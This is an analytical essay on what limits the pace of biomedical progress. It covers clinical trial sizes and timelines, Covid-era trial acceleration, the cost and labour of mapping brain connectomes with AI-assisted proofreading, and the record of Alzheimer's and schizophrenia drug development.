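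Suppose that patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 points and a drug lowers it by 3 points more than a placebo does. The trial needs 16 × 5² = 400 patients per group, or 800 in all. A trial of a drug that lowers it by 6 points more than a placebo needs 16 × 2.5² = 100 per group, or 200 in all. Doubling the effect cuts the number of patients needed to a quarter, because the precision of an average improves only with the square root of the number of people in it.

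The stronger drug's trial needs three quarters fewer patients, so at $53,000 a patient it would cost about $11 million instead of $42 million. If hospitals recruit 50 patients a month, recruitment would take 4 months instead of 16. But if each patient has to take the drug for a year, the whole trial would take 16 months instead of 28, a reduction of less than half.

When a trial counts events such as fractures or deaths, its statistical power depends on the number of events rather than the number of patients. To show that a drug prevents a fifth of fractures, researchers need roughly 630 fractures across the treated and untreated groups. If 2% of untreated people break a bone each year, a trial with 10,000 participants would have about 180 fractures a year and take three and a half years. If 10% did, a trial with 2,000 participants would take the same time.

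A stronger drug would also shorten the trial. If it prevented two fifths of fractures instead of one fifth, about 120 fractures would be enough, and the trial of 10,000 people could in principle finish in nine months. But researchers might have to wait longer for the drug to strengthen bone, and regulators would want to know about side effects that take years to appear.

### How far Covid-19 compressed trials

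During the pandemic, companies took vaccines from a genetic sequence to authorised use in less than a year. These vaccines went through the same phases of human trials as others, according to *SARS-CoV-2 vaccines*. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that in the fastest programme, Moderna and US government scientists settled on a sequence on 13 January 2020, and the first volunteer received the vaccine 63 days later.

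Companies overlapped the stages much more than usual. According to *The quest for more effective vaccine markets*, they started large Phase 3 trials and built factories before they could be confident the vaccines worked. They could afford this because the US government put more than $18 billion into developing the vaccines and buying doses in advance. Regulators also reviewed results as they arrived instead of waiting for a complete application.

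The vaccine trials were also quick because Covid-19 was spreading so fast that infections accumulated within months, and the vaccines had very large effects. Pfizer and BioNTech's trial enrolled more than 43,000 people, but 170 cases of the disease were enough to establish its main result, since 162 of them were in the placebo group.

Britain's RECOVERY trial, which tested existing drugs on hospital patients, was even quicker. It began recruiting nine days after the researchers submitted their plan, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals had joined by 8 June 2020, less than twelve weeks after recruitment began, or about 140 a day. According to the same paper, the researchers announced on 16 June that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid,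 saved lives. It reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial also showed that hydroxychloroquine, which many people had promoted, did not work.

RECOVERY's researchers minimized the work of enrolling a patient so that busy hospitals could take part. They used simple entry rules, let doctors and patients know which drug each patient got, and mainly counted deaths within 28 days. *Large simple randomized controlled trials* traces this design to ISIS-2, a heart attack trial from the 1980s, so the design doesn't require a pandemic. But regulators did make an unusual effort. *How COVID-19 has changed medical research funding* reports that British approvals, which can take months or even years, took days, and that the government ordered the health service to share patient records for Covid research.

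*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* argues that all this proves trial timelines are choices, and that the advance was organisational rather than scientific. This is largely true of permissions, contracts and the gaps between phases. Other diseases could have simple forms and quick approvals too, if governments wanted them enough. But researchers could count deaths at 28 days only because Covid-19 killed quickly, and they found 140 patients a day because it had filled the hospitals. A trial for a disease that takes ten years to disable someone would have neither advantage.

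### Whether better drugs would shorten trials

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei speculated that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, an Asimov Press essay, that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if everyone is confident that a drug works, hospitals still have to recruit patients, and patients still have to take the drug for long enough to show a benefit.

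Her best example is osteoporosis, which makes bones fragile. Rats without ovaries are an unusually good animal model for it, and almost 84% of Phase 3 trials succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases, so predictive validity is already high. Yet only two drugs remain in late-stage development, because a Phase 3 trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Fractures are too rare, and depend too much on events such as falls, for a smaller trial to show clearly whether a drug prevents them.

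This shows that a higher success rate alone won't produce fast trials, but better drugs still might. A drug can be almost certain to work and still have a modest effect, and the number of patients a trial needs depends on the size of the effect. Amodei's forecast is therefore more plausible if AI finds much stronger drugs than if it only finds more reliable ones.

The fastest recent programmes support this reply. Smith and colleagues found that these programmes often had drugs with large effects, narrowly chosen patients and early measures of success. Sotorasib, a lung cancer drug, went from its first human trial to approval in about 2.8 years. Amgen tested it only in patients whose tumours had a particular mutation. The FDA approved it because tumours shrank in about 36% of them, on condition that Amgen ran further trials. But Smith and colleagues selected these programmes because they were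 fast, and companies may have tried the same approach with many other drugs that failed.

Choosing the right patients can shrink a trial even more than improving the drug. Suppose the blood pressure drug above lowers pressure by 12 points in a quarter of patients and does nothing for the others. The average effect is 3 points, so the trial needs 800 patients. If a test could identify the responders, the trial would need only about 50 patients, whom researchers could find by screening about 200 people.

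AI may be well suited to finding such patients. In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan describes how Artera AI used stored samples from old Phase 3 trials to build a test, now authorised by the FDA, that predicts which men with prostate cancer will respond to a hormone treatment. Mahajan works on patient selection at Noetik, so he has a stake in the idea, but he says it's "not obviously true" that this kind of work has brought benefits yet. He also describes Unlearn.AI, a company that uses past trials to simulate a comparison group. If regulators accepted that in place of a placebo group, a trial could recruit half as many people, though any difference between past and present patients could be mistaken for an effect of the drug.

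Surrogate endpoints can shorten the wait for results. They are early signs, such as a shrinking tumour or denser bone, that stand in for what patients care about, such as living longer or avoiding fractures. Brown and colleagues found that drugs with accelerated approval, which lets the FDA rely on such signs, spent about 3.0 years less in development (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5). Some of that difference may be because the FDA gives accelerated approval to drugs that already look impressive.

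Investors put more money into research when trials are shorter. Teslo cites a study of cancer research in which the FDA had accepted surrogate endpoints for about 92% of approvals in blood cancers but only about half in solid tumours. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research spending. If AI improves drugs but not endpoints, she expects investors to keep favouring diseases whose trials give quick results, while research on ageing and other slow conditions falls further behind.

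A surrogate can also mislead, and the dispute over Alzheimer's biomarkers is about this risk. Proving that a surrogate is reliable takes long trials or data from many earlier trials. Researchers spent 12 years trying to get bone density accepted for osteoporosis trials, and Teslo blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow official process rather than the science. AI could analyse pooled data quickly, but companies would have to agree to share it first.

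### AI, paperwork and new rules

Companies already use AI to search health records for eligible patients, choose hospitals and draft documents. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) cites an estimate that such tools could shorten the clinical phase by more than 20%, or over a year and a half on an eight-year path. But this is a forecast, and OpenAI sells AI to drug companies. Roland finds no evidence in the industry's 2025 data that AI has improved overall speed.

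Sertkaya and Berger asked a panel of experts how much various reforms would save. The experts' answers imply that simpler trial plans with fewer changes would cut the full cost of developing a drug by 22%, standard contracts by 15%, and a more efficient FDA review with better communication by 27%. These are informed guesses, and some seem high. Sertkaya and Berger also note that the list of reforms dates from 2016 to 2018, before the pandemic made remote visits and monitoring common.

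The effects of shared ethics review are among the best measured. In Goyal and colleagues' heart trials, sites that relied on one central committee got ethics and site approval in a median of 78 days, compared with 165 days for sites that used their own committees. The sites with central review also enrolled their first patient 88 days sooner. They may have been better organised to begin with, but the gap is large and appeared in both the older and the newer trials.

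Teslo wants the United States to go further and copy Australia, where most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and the company just notifies the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that Australian sites start about twice as fast. The change would help small early trials most, and these also produce the human data that AI systems lack.

Governments changed several rules and practices in 2025 and 2026. The FDA began using AI in its own reviews in May 2025, and the next month it announced vouchers for selected drugs, promising a decision within one or two months. In December 2025 it approved the use of an AI tool, AIM-NASH, to assess liver disease in trials. China's regulator said in September 2025 that it would review applications for certain trials of innovative drugs within 30 working days, half the usual limit. Britain wrote into law a single trial application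 that goes to both the regulator and an ethics committee, in regulations that took effect on 28 April 2026.

Faster reviews are worth a lot to companies but have only a small effect on total development time. Brown and colleagues report that firms have paid $100 million or more for an older kind of voucher that shortens the FDA's review target by four months, which works out to nearly $1 million a day. Those vouchers buy priority review, which cut review times by an average of 103 days, but Brown and colleagues could not detect any change in the overall length of development.

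Most of the newer reforms are too recent to measure. If a hospital received a trial plan on the day the British rules took effect and moved at the median pace Goyal and colleagues found in North America, it would enrol its first patient in January 2027.

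## Mapping the brain's wiring and predicting its activity

To map a brain, researchers preserve the brain of a dead animal, photograph it in thin slices and do most of the remaining work on computers. They don't have to recruit patients or wait for a disease to progress. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows the neurons in a nervous system and the connections between them.

Automation has clearly raised output in brain mapping. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that, adjusted for inflation, mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first connectome, that of a worm, and roughly $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. The cost has therefore halved about every five years since 1986, while under Eroom's law the research cost of a new drug doubled every nine years. But neuroscientists want these maps to explain how brains work,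 and explanations have come much more slowly.

### How researchers make a connectome

Synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another, are too small for an ordinary light microscope to show clearly. Researchers therefore harden the brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images, follows each neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses. Google's flood-filling networks, for example, trace a neuron by starting from a point inside it and adding neighbouring points that belong to the same cell.

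Cutting and photographing the tissue is slow but largely automatic. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes how the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of the part of a mouse's brain that processes sight. A machine cut the tissue into 27,972 slices over 12 days, while people watched around the clock, ready to stop it if it was about to lose several slices in a row. Five microscopes then photographed the slices over about six months.

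The tracing software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces (a split error) or joins parts of two neurons (a merge error). If it joins a neuron that detects light to one that moves a leg, the map will show a direct route from eye to leg that doesn't exist. People therefore check and correct the tracing, which is called proofreading. For the map of half a fly's brain in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, proofreaders first looked for neurons with unusual shapes, a likely sign of a merge error, and then joined the largest remaining pieces. FlyWire, the first map of a whole adult fly's brain, took about three million corrections, according to *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

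### From 302 neurons to 166,000

The table's worm figures come from Google's *Mouse brain research is helping us better understand human minds*, and its FlyWire figures come from *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024). The figures for the other two fly maps come from *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026), and the mouse figures come from Zanichelli and colleagues.

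| Year | Animal and region | Neurons | Human work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Worm, whole nervous system | 302 | 16 years of mostly manual mapping |
| 2020 | Female fruit fly, half the brain | 25,000 | Proofread |
| 2024 | Female fruit fly, whole brain (FlyWire) | 139,255 | Proofread |
| 2025 | Mouse, 0.2% of the brain (MICrONS) | About 120,000 | Small share proofread so far |
| 2026 | Male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 166,000 | Proofread over several years |

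Much of the work of mapping a brain now comes after the imaging, as FlyWire's timetable shows. Researchers began preparing the fly's brain in 2013, and by 2018 they had cut it into 7,050 slices and taken 21 million pictures, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Unveil the First-Ever Complete Map of an Adult Fruit Fly’s Brain*. The finished connectome came out six years later. Fly researchers around the world first corrected the reconstructions of the neurons they cared about, and teams at Princeton and Cambridge made most of the remaining corrections with help from volunteers.

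### What a whole mouse brain would take

A mouse's brain has about 70 million neurons, roughly 500 times as many as a fly's. *Autoproof* (2025) puts the proofreading of a large reconstruction at 50 to 100 person-years, and *Probe-EM* (2026) puts a fly's brain at "tens of person-years", so 50 is a reasonable round figure for the fly. If a mouse neuron took no longer to correct than a fly neuron,

proofreading for a mouse = 50 × (70,000,000 ÷ 139,255) ≈ 25,000 person-years

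*Scaling up connectomics*, a report by the British medical charity Wellcome, gives a figure four times as high, about 100,000 person-years, or a century of work for a thousand full-time proofreaders. Mouse neurons are larger and make more connections, which probably explains most of the difference. Software found about 930 synapses per neuron in the fly's brain and about 4,400 per neuron in the cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. Scaling the fly's 50 person-years by synapses instead of neurons gives about 117,000 person-years. The close match is partly luck, since the cortex isn't typical of the whole brain, but it suggests that Wellcome's figure was about right for the tools of the time.

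The tools have since improved greatly. Google's newest tracing system, PATHFINDER, assembles fragments of neurons and checks whether the resulting shapes are plausible. In *AI-generated synthetic neurons speed up brain mapping*, Januszewski and Rieger (2026) cut PATHFINDER's errors by 4.4% by adding artificial neuron shapes to its training data. They calculate that this would save 157 person-years of proofreading on a whole mouse brain. If labour is proportional to errors, proofreading PATHFINDER's output before this improvement would have taken about 157 ÷ 0.044 ≈ 3,600 person-years, about 1/28 of Wellcome's estimate. The largest gain reported for PATHFINDER, an 84-fold increase in proofreading speed, would reduce Wellcome's estimate to about 1,200 person-years.

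Both numbers are extrapolated from tests on small pieces of mouse cortex, and a whole brain will contain damaged slices and types of neuron that the tests didn't include. Even so, the fall in labour is probably real and very large. *Probe-EM* reports that another tool cut manual proofreading time by a third in its own test. The savings from different tools won't simply multiply, though, because the tools fix some of the same errors.

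Proofreading a mouse connectome would still cost $7 billion to $21 billion, according to a 2023 Wellcome estimate that Schons reports in *Building Brains on a Computer*. That works out to $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year. E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit developing a rival method, adapts Wellcome's figures for the other steps.

| Step | Wellcome's labour estimate | With 3,600 person-years of proofreading |
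|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Aligning and tracing by software | $0.8 billion | $0.8 billion |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $0.25–0.75 billion |
| Total | $8–22 billion | $1.4–1.9 billion |

Labour falls 28-fold, but the total cost falls only 6- to 12-fold because the other steps cost as much as before. Running the software becomes the most expensive step. This is the bottleneck effect, but computing is a much easier bottleneck to manage than human labour because it keeps getting cheaper.

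E11 Bio hopes to avoid most of the proofreading. Its method makes each neuron produce its own combination of proteins, a barcode that lets software match two fragments of the same neuron even across a gap. The method also expands the tissue so that cheaper light microscopes can show the synapses. E11 Bio expects this to cut the cost of mapping a whole brain at least 100-fold, and Marblestone and Payne, in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment*, suggest a price closer to $30 million in the near future. Payne runs E11 Bio, so these are not independent forecasts, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain with any method. Wellcome considered mapping one a reasonable goal for the next 10 to 15 years.

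### How much proofreading AI can take over

Proofreaders leave a record of every correction, and these records are good training data. For *ConnectomeBench2*, Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) collected 716,485 expert decisions from mouse, human, zebrafish and fly maps. A model trained on them matched human accuracy at correcting split errors and spotting merge errors.

General-purpose AI models don't yet have this skill without training. Li and colleagues tested several on images from the same collection, using a score on which guessing earns 50%. Most open models scored close to 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did better, but neither scored above 77%, even with four worked examples. After training on the expert decisions, an open model, Gemma 4 12B, scored 95% on split errors and 91% on merge errors, about the same as a specialist network. On species it hadn't been trained on, it did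 better than the specialist networks on merge errors, but the best specialists did better on split errors. For example, when trained only on mice and flies, it scored 77% on merge errors in human tissue, compared with 67% for the best specialist.

At 95% accuracy, a system that made three million decisions, as many as FlyWire's corrections, would get about 150,000 wrong. The model trained by Brown, Farkas and colleagues gives confidence scores that match its accuracy on familiar kinds of tissue, so people could check only the low-confidence cases. The scores are less reliable on unfamiliar tissue, where the help would be most valuable. In one real project, *Autoproof*'s automatic corrections did the equivalent of four person-years of work, a useful but small part of the 50 to 100 that such a map requires.

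### What the maps have explained

The best example of predicting function from wiring comes from feeding in flies. Shiu and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated the whole brain using FlyWire's map. Each simulated neuron adds up the signals it receives, which fade over time, and fires if the total passes a threshold. The model includes which neurons connect, how many synapses they share and whether each neuron probably excites or inhibits others, but almost nothing else about individual cells.

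When the researchers gave this simulated brain a sweet taste, it produced the signal to stick out the tongue (The New York Times, 2024). Flies were already known to do this, so it is more impressive that the model predicted which neurons could trigger the movement. The team then used light to activate such neurons in living flies, and the flies' behaviour supported the predictions. However, the route from taste to tongue is short, and the model leaves out hunger and learning, so it may do worse on behaviour that depends on a fly's internal state or past.

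The MICrONS team recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse while it watched videos, then mapped the wiring of the same tissue. Neurons that responded to similar things tended to connect to each other, even across different layers and areas of the cortex. Earlier studies had found this pattern on a smaller scale. The pattern is a general rule, but it doesn't explain how the mouse recognises what it sees.

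The worm is the strongest evidence that wiring alone is not enough. It has only 302 neurons, its connectome has been public for 40 years, and researchers have since mapped about ten more. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best simulations reproduce only basic behaviours.

Randi and colleagues (2023) found part of the reason in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They switched on the worm's neurons one at a time with light and measured how others responded, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what models based on the wiring predicted. Some neurons influenced each other without any direct connection, by releasing small proteins that drift through the tissue. A wiring map doesn't show these signals, and it shows the strength of each synapse only roughly. The team's measurements also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than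 the wiring did.

The worm is a slightly unfair test of connectomes, because for most of those 40 years nobody could record many of its neurons at once, and few people have worked on the problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulating brains.

### Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?

In their 2017 paper *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording asked whether neuroscience's usual methods would explain a system that people already understand. They simulated the 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early Atari games. They had its complete wiring, could record every transistor at every moment, and could remove any part, so their data was better than any neuroscientist has on a brain.

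They treated three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders, as the chip's behaviours, and removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Nearly half of the removals had no effect on any game, and nearly half stopped all three. A few hundred affected some games but not others. Each transistor performs a tiny logical operation that some games need and others don't, so it would be a mistake to conclude, as a neuroscientist might, that some of these were "Donkey Kong transistors".

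Jonas and Kording also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the screen, much as neuroscientists look for neurons that respond to light. Some transistors tracked brightness closely even though they had no direct role in controlling it. Other standard analyses found real patterns too, but none produced the explanation an engineer would give of how the chip fetches instructions, stores numbers and does sums.

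One objection is that brains differ from chips. Engineers designed the 6502 with little redundancy, while a brain often keeps working after it loses single neurons. Damage to larger brain areas can also be informative, as when a stroke in a particular area leaves someone unable to speak. Jonas and Kording accept that the two systems differ but argue that a method meant to explain complex systems should at least work on a much simpler one.

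A better reply is that the study used the methods crudely. A good experimenter would start by giving the chip simple sums instead of Donkey Kong, and by changing one number at a time might well find the circuit that adds. This seems right, and it makes the study less damning for neuroscience as people practise it. But choosing sums requires a guess about what the chip is for, so collecting more data still doesn't replace having a good hypothesis.

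### Predicting what neurons will do next

AI can sometimes predict a system that nobody can explain, so some researchers now test models of the brain by how well they forecast its activity. *ZAPBench* (2025) does this for young zebrafish, which are transparent enough for a microscope to record nearly the whole brain at once. The researchers showed a fish various moving images while recording more than 70,000 of its neurons. Models receive a stretch of past activity and forecast roughly the next 30 seconds.

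The first models made smaller errors than simple rules, such as assuming that each neuron will stay at its recent average, but they could still improve a lot. They did better than many virtual cell models did against similar baselines. This comparison slightly favors the brain models, because brain activity changes gradually, which makes it easier to predict from the recent past.

Predicting activity in mouse visual cortex is easier in one respect, because researchers know exactly what the animal is watching. In the 2023 Sensorium competition, teams predicted how neurons would respond to new videos. The winner's predictions had a correlation of about 0.29 with activity in single viewings, compared with about 0.20 for the organisers' best baseline, a neural network. Much of the remaining error is unavoidable, because a neuron responds differently each time the mouse sees the same video. Princeton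 University (2025) describes models built from the MICrONS recordings as "digital twins" that researchers can use to develop hypotheses before testing them in animals.

These forecasts can all be made without a connectome. Checking whether wiring data improves them is a good test of how useful the maps are, and that test is becoming possible. Januszewski and Jain report that Google has released a preliminary dataset with both the activity and the wiring of the same young zebrafish. If adding the wiring clearly improves a model's forecasts, the map contains information about function that recordings alone don't provide.

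### Data, theory or intervention

A shortage of data still seriously limits this work in mammals. Researchers have mapped only a tiny part of the mouse brain, and the largest recordings cover about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain's total. In small animals, the kind of data matters more than the amount. If two neurons become active together, one may be driving the other or a third may be driving both, and longer recordings often won't show which. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want more experiments that switch chosen neurons on or off and measure the effects.

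Testing every pair of neurons this way is barely possible even in the worm, and a fly's brain has about 19 billion ordered pairs. A connectome can narrow the search. The neurons in FlyWire share 54.5 million synapses, so fewer than 0.3% of the pairs can be directly connected by one. Researchers can start with those pairs, as Shiu and colleagues did with the help of their model, but they would miss signals that don't travel through synapses, like the worm's drifting proteins.

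Theory will probably matter more once such data exist. The microprocessor study suggests that even complete data and unlimited freedom to intervene would not be enough without good ideas about what a brain is computing. But predictions about the worm failed for a more basic reason, which is that researchers lacked information about how its neurons affect each other. For now, the limited ability to intervene in living brains seems to be the main obstacle in small animals, and for mammals researchers also lack the wiring data.

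The Janelia Research Campus, which led the work on the male fly's connectome, is now putting more effort into experiments with living animals. According to NPR's *Is a transparent fish the future of brain science?* (2026), it expects to raise the number of scientists working on *Danionella*, a tiny transparent fish, from about 10 to 100 or more, so that they can watch a whole brain while it controls behaviour such as social interaction. Researchers worked on the mouse's preserved cortex around the clock for six months, but they can't do that with a fish that has to be alive and behaving normally.

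## Drugs for Alzheimer's disease and psychiatric illness

Companies developing brain drugs, like neuroscientists, can do very little to a living brain. Cancer specialists can biopsy a tumour before and after treatment, but Alzheimer's researchers get most of their brain tissue from patients who have died, often decades after the disease began, so researchers can learn little from it about how the disease started.

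A drug's effects are also hard to measure. Most trials in early Alzheimer's disease use an 18-point scale called the CDR-SB. A clinician interviews the patient and someone close to them, then scores six areas, such as memory and personal care. In schizophrenia trials, clinicians rate 30 symptoms on a scale called the PANSS. These ratings vary with the interviewer and the day, and many patients improve on a placebo.

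Animal models are less useful for Alzheimer's disease and psychiatric illness than for most other diseases. Mice don't naturally get Alzheimer's, so researchers give them human mutations, but most of these mice lose few neurons. Mice also can't report psychiatric symptoms such as hearing voices. Scannell, a former neuroscientist, told Lubroth that models of neurodegeneration are "typically wrong".

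### Success rates and development times

RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reports Tufts University's success rates for 1995–2007. *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models* gives success rates for 2006–2015 from an analysis by the trade group BIO. BIO published an update for 2011–2020.

| Period | Likelihood of approval, brain drugs | Comparison |
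|---|---|---|
| 1995–2007 | 6.2% (all nervous-system drugs) | 13.3% (all other drugs) |
| 2006–2015 | 6.2% (psychiatry) | 9.6% (all drugs) |
| 2011–2020 | 5.9% (neurology), 7.3% (psychiatry) | 7.9% (all drugs) |

The gap seems to have narrowed, mostly because other drugs now fail more often. In 2006–2015, psychiatric drugs had the lowest Phase 2 success rate of 14 disease areas, 24% compared with 31% overall.

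Nervous-system drugs also typically spend more time in trials and regulatory review than other drugs, partly because researchers struggle to find and measure suitable outcomes, according to Tufts University's research centre Tufts CSDD (2018). The median enrolment time for these trials rose from 9.5 months in 2019 to 13.4 months in 2024, according to IQVIA's *Mind over matter* (2025).

Drug development has gone much worse for Alzheimer's disease than for the average disease. *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease* (Li and Gozes, 2026) cites a review of Phase 2 and 3 trials registered from 2004 onwards, which counted 98 failed compounds and two successes. The success rate was therefore 2%, compared with about 18% across all diseases. Development also took 7.6 years, compared with 5.5 across all diseases, and cost more than twice as much. Both successes are doubtful, since Biogen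 has abandoned one, aducanumab, and the other won approval only in China.

### The amyloid hypothesis

Most of the effort went into amyloid beta, a protein fragment that two enzymes cut from a larger protein. It clumps into plaques between neurons. According to the amyloid hypothesis, this build-up triggers the rest of the disease, including the tangles of another protein, tau, inside neurons.

The genetic evidence for amyloid as a drug target is strong. People in some families inherit mutations that increase amyloid or make it stickier, and they develop Alzheimer's disease young. A rare variant found in Iceland lowers amyloid production and protects carriers from the disease. Genetic evidence of this kind predicts success in other diseases, so amyloid was a good target by that standard.

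The FDA approved no new Alzheimer's drug between memantine in 2003 and aducanumab in 2021, according to *Personalized Management and Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease*. Companies first tried to block the enzymes that produce amyloid. *Alzheimer's Disease Drug Development Pipeline 2020* (Sabbagh, 2020) lists five drugs targeting one of these enzymes, BACE, that companies abandoned because of safety problems or lack of benefit. One of them, verubecestat, cut amyloid in patients' spinal fluid by more than 60% but didn't slow their decline. In a second trial, in people with milder symptoms, those on the higher dose declined slightly faster than those on placebo.

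The drugs may have come too late to prevent amyloid's damage. The enzymes also cut other proteins that neurons need, so blocking them may do harm. The genetic evidence could not distinguish these possibilities, because people with a protective variant have it from birth and their enzymes still work normally on other proteins.

In March 2019 Biogen stopped two nearly identical Phase 3 trials of aducanumab, an antibody that clears amyloid plaques, because an interim analysis predicted failure. In October it announced that, with more data, one of the trials was positive. The FDA granted accelerated approval in 2021 on the grounds that clearing plaques was reasonably likely to help patients. Critics objected that other drugs had lowered amyloid without helping patients, so plaques were an unproven surrogate for clinical benefit.

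### Lecanemab and donanemab

Trials of two later antibodies, lecanemab (van Dyck et al., 2023) and donanemab (Sims et al., 2023), gave clearer results. Both trials randomly assigned people with early Alzheimer's disease and confirmed amyloid to the drug or a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who got which.

| | Lecanemab | Donanemab |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Treatment | Infusion every two weeks | Infusion every four weeks, until plaques cleared |
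| Length | 18 months | 76 weeks |
| Average decline on the CDR-SB, drug and placebo | 1.21 and 1.66 points | 1.72 and 2.42 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points (27%) | 0.70 points (29%) |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug and placebo | 12.6% and 1.7% | 24.0% and 2.1% |

Most of the swelling caused no symptoms, but the donanemab investigators linked three deaths to the drug. The risk is higher in people with APOE4, a gene variant that also raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease.

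If patients on placebo declined steadily, the decline in those on lecanemab lagged theirs by about five months after 18 months. Whether families would notice the difference of half a point on an 18-point scale is still disputed. The difference was also hard to detect statistically because patients varied so much. The trial's margin of error implies that individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, more than the average decline.

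These trials showed that removing amyloid slows Alzheimer's disease, which decades of genetics and mouse experiments had suggested but could not establish. They also showed that clearing most of the plaques slows decline by only about a quarter. Doctors needed that figure to weigh the benefit against brain swelling, brain bleeding and an infusion every two weeks, so even a perfect prediction that lecanemab "works" would not have been enough.

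Supporters hope the benefit grows with time. pharmaphorum's *Mixed results for experimental Alzheimer's therapies at CTAD* (2026) reports that people who took lecanemab for five years were 36% less likely to progress to the next stage of the disease than untreated people in other studies. That comparison was not randomised, and people who keep up infusions for five years may have been healthier from the start. Donanemab's maker, Lilly, is running a more informative trial in people who have amyloid but no symptoms, according to Redacción Médica's *El alzhéimer cambia de paradigma y prepara el terreno para su tratamiento* (2026).

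### Why semaglutide failed

Semaglutide, a GLP-1 drug for diabetes and obesity, looked promising for Alzheimer's disease in health records. One analysis drawing on 116 million American records found that people with type 2 diabetes who took it had fewer new Alzheimer's diagnoses than people on other diabetes drugs. Several other research groups found a similar pattern for GLP-1 drugs.

Novo Nordisk tested semaglutide in two Phase 3 trials, evoke and evoke+, with 3,808 patients who had early Alzheimer's disease and confirmed amyloid. After two years, patients in evoke had worsened by 2.3 points on the CDR-SB with either semaglutide or placebo. In evoke+, they had worsened by 2.2 points with semaglutide and 2.1 with placebo. The confidence intervals rule out a benefit larger than 0.35 points in evoke and 0.17 in evoke+, so semaglutide is very unlikely to be as effective as lecanemab. Novo Nordisk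 announced the failure in November 2025.

Mecca (2026), in *Considering evoke and evoke+ outcomes for future Alzheimer's disease drug development*, describes two likely reasons. The trial patients had less diabetes, inflammation and vascular disease than the people in the health records, so there was less for the drug to correct. Little of the drug also reached the brain. *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties* reports that the concentration in spinal fluid is less than 0.1% of that in blood. The health records may also have been misleading. In a British study, people prescribed GLP-1 drugs had about the same risk of dementia as those prescribed an alternative. A difference appeared only among people who kept taking the GLP-1 drugs, and they may have been healthier anyway.

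A sceptic could have predicted this failure from drug levels in spinal fluid alone, and a small study to measure them would have cost far less than two Phase 3 trials. But only a trial in patients could rule out that semaglutide protects the brain indirectly, through blood vessels or inflammation. The drug also lowered several markers of Alzheimer's disease in spinal fluid, including forms of tau, so it might have looked like a success if regulators had accepted those markers as surrogates.

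Language models would probably have suggested semaglutide for Alzheimer's disease too. Li and Gozes describe a study in which researchers asked GPT-4 for existing drugs that might treat the disease, and semaglutide was among its suggestions. The drugs it named most often were simply those that papers often mention alongside the disease.

### New results in 2026

The most encouraging result of 2026 came from Biogen's diranersen, a short strand of synthetic genetic material that makes cells produce less tau protein. Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*, reports that patients on the lowest dose in a Phase 2 trial declined 38% less over 96 weeks than those who started on placebo, a difference of 1.09 points. That point difference is more than twice lecanemab's, though over a slightly longer period.

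Oddly, higher doses did no better than the low dose, as Bell (2026) also points out in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs*. If lowering tau helps, lowering it further should usually help more, unless the extra drug does harm or the low dose's apparent benefit was due to chance. An investigator quoted by Breindl (2026), in *Celia trial*, called the trial a proof of concept. Biogen plans to begin Phase 3 in 2027, so a firm answer is unlikely before about 2030.

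The other large result came from a Phase 3 trial of 1,535 people, in which AR1001, a pill related to Viagra, failed to slow decline significantly. Its maker, AriBio, emphasises a 31% slowing among patients who took no other Alzheimer's drug, but later trials often fail to confirm subgroup results. An earlier AR1001 trial with 210 patients had already missed both of its main goals. Better use of existing evidence, which would not have required AI, might well have spared patients the large trial.

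### Schizophrenia drugs and the value of watching patients

Drugs for schizophrenia have a different history, because doctors found the first ones by watching patients. In the early 1950s, the French surgeon Henri Laborit noticed that chlorpromazine, a relative of antihistamines, left people calm and detached before operations. Psychiatrists in Paris tried it on patients with psychosis, and their hallucinations and delusions faded. Scientists learned only later that the drug blocks receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. For about seventy years, nearly every new antipsychotic also blocked these receptors.

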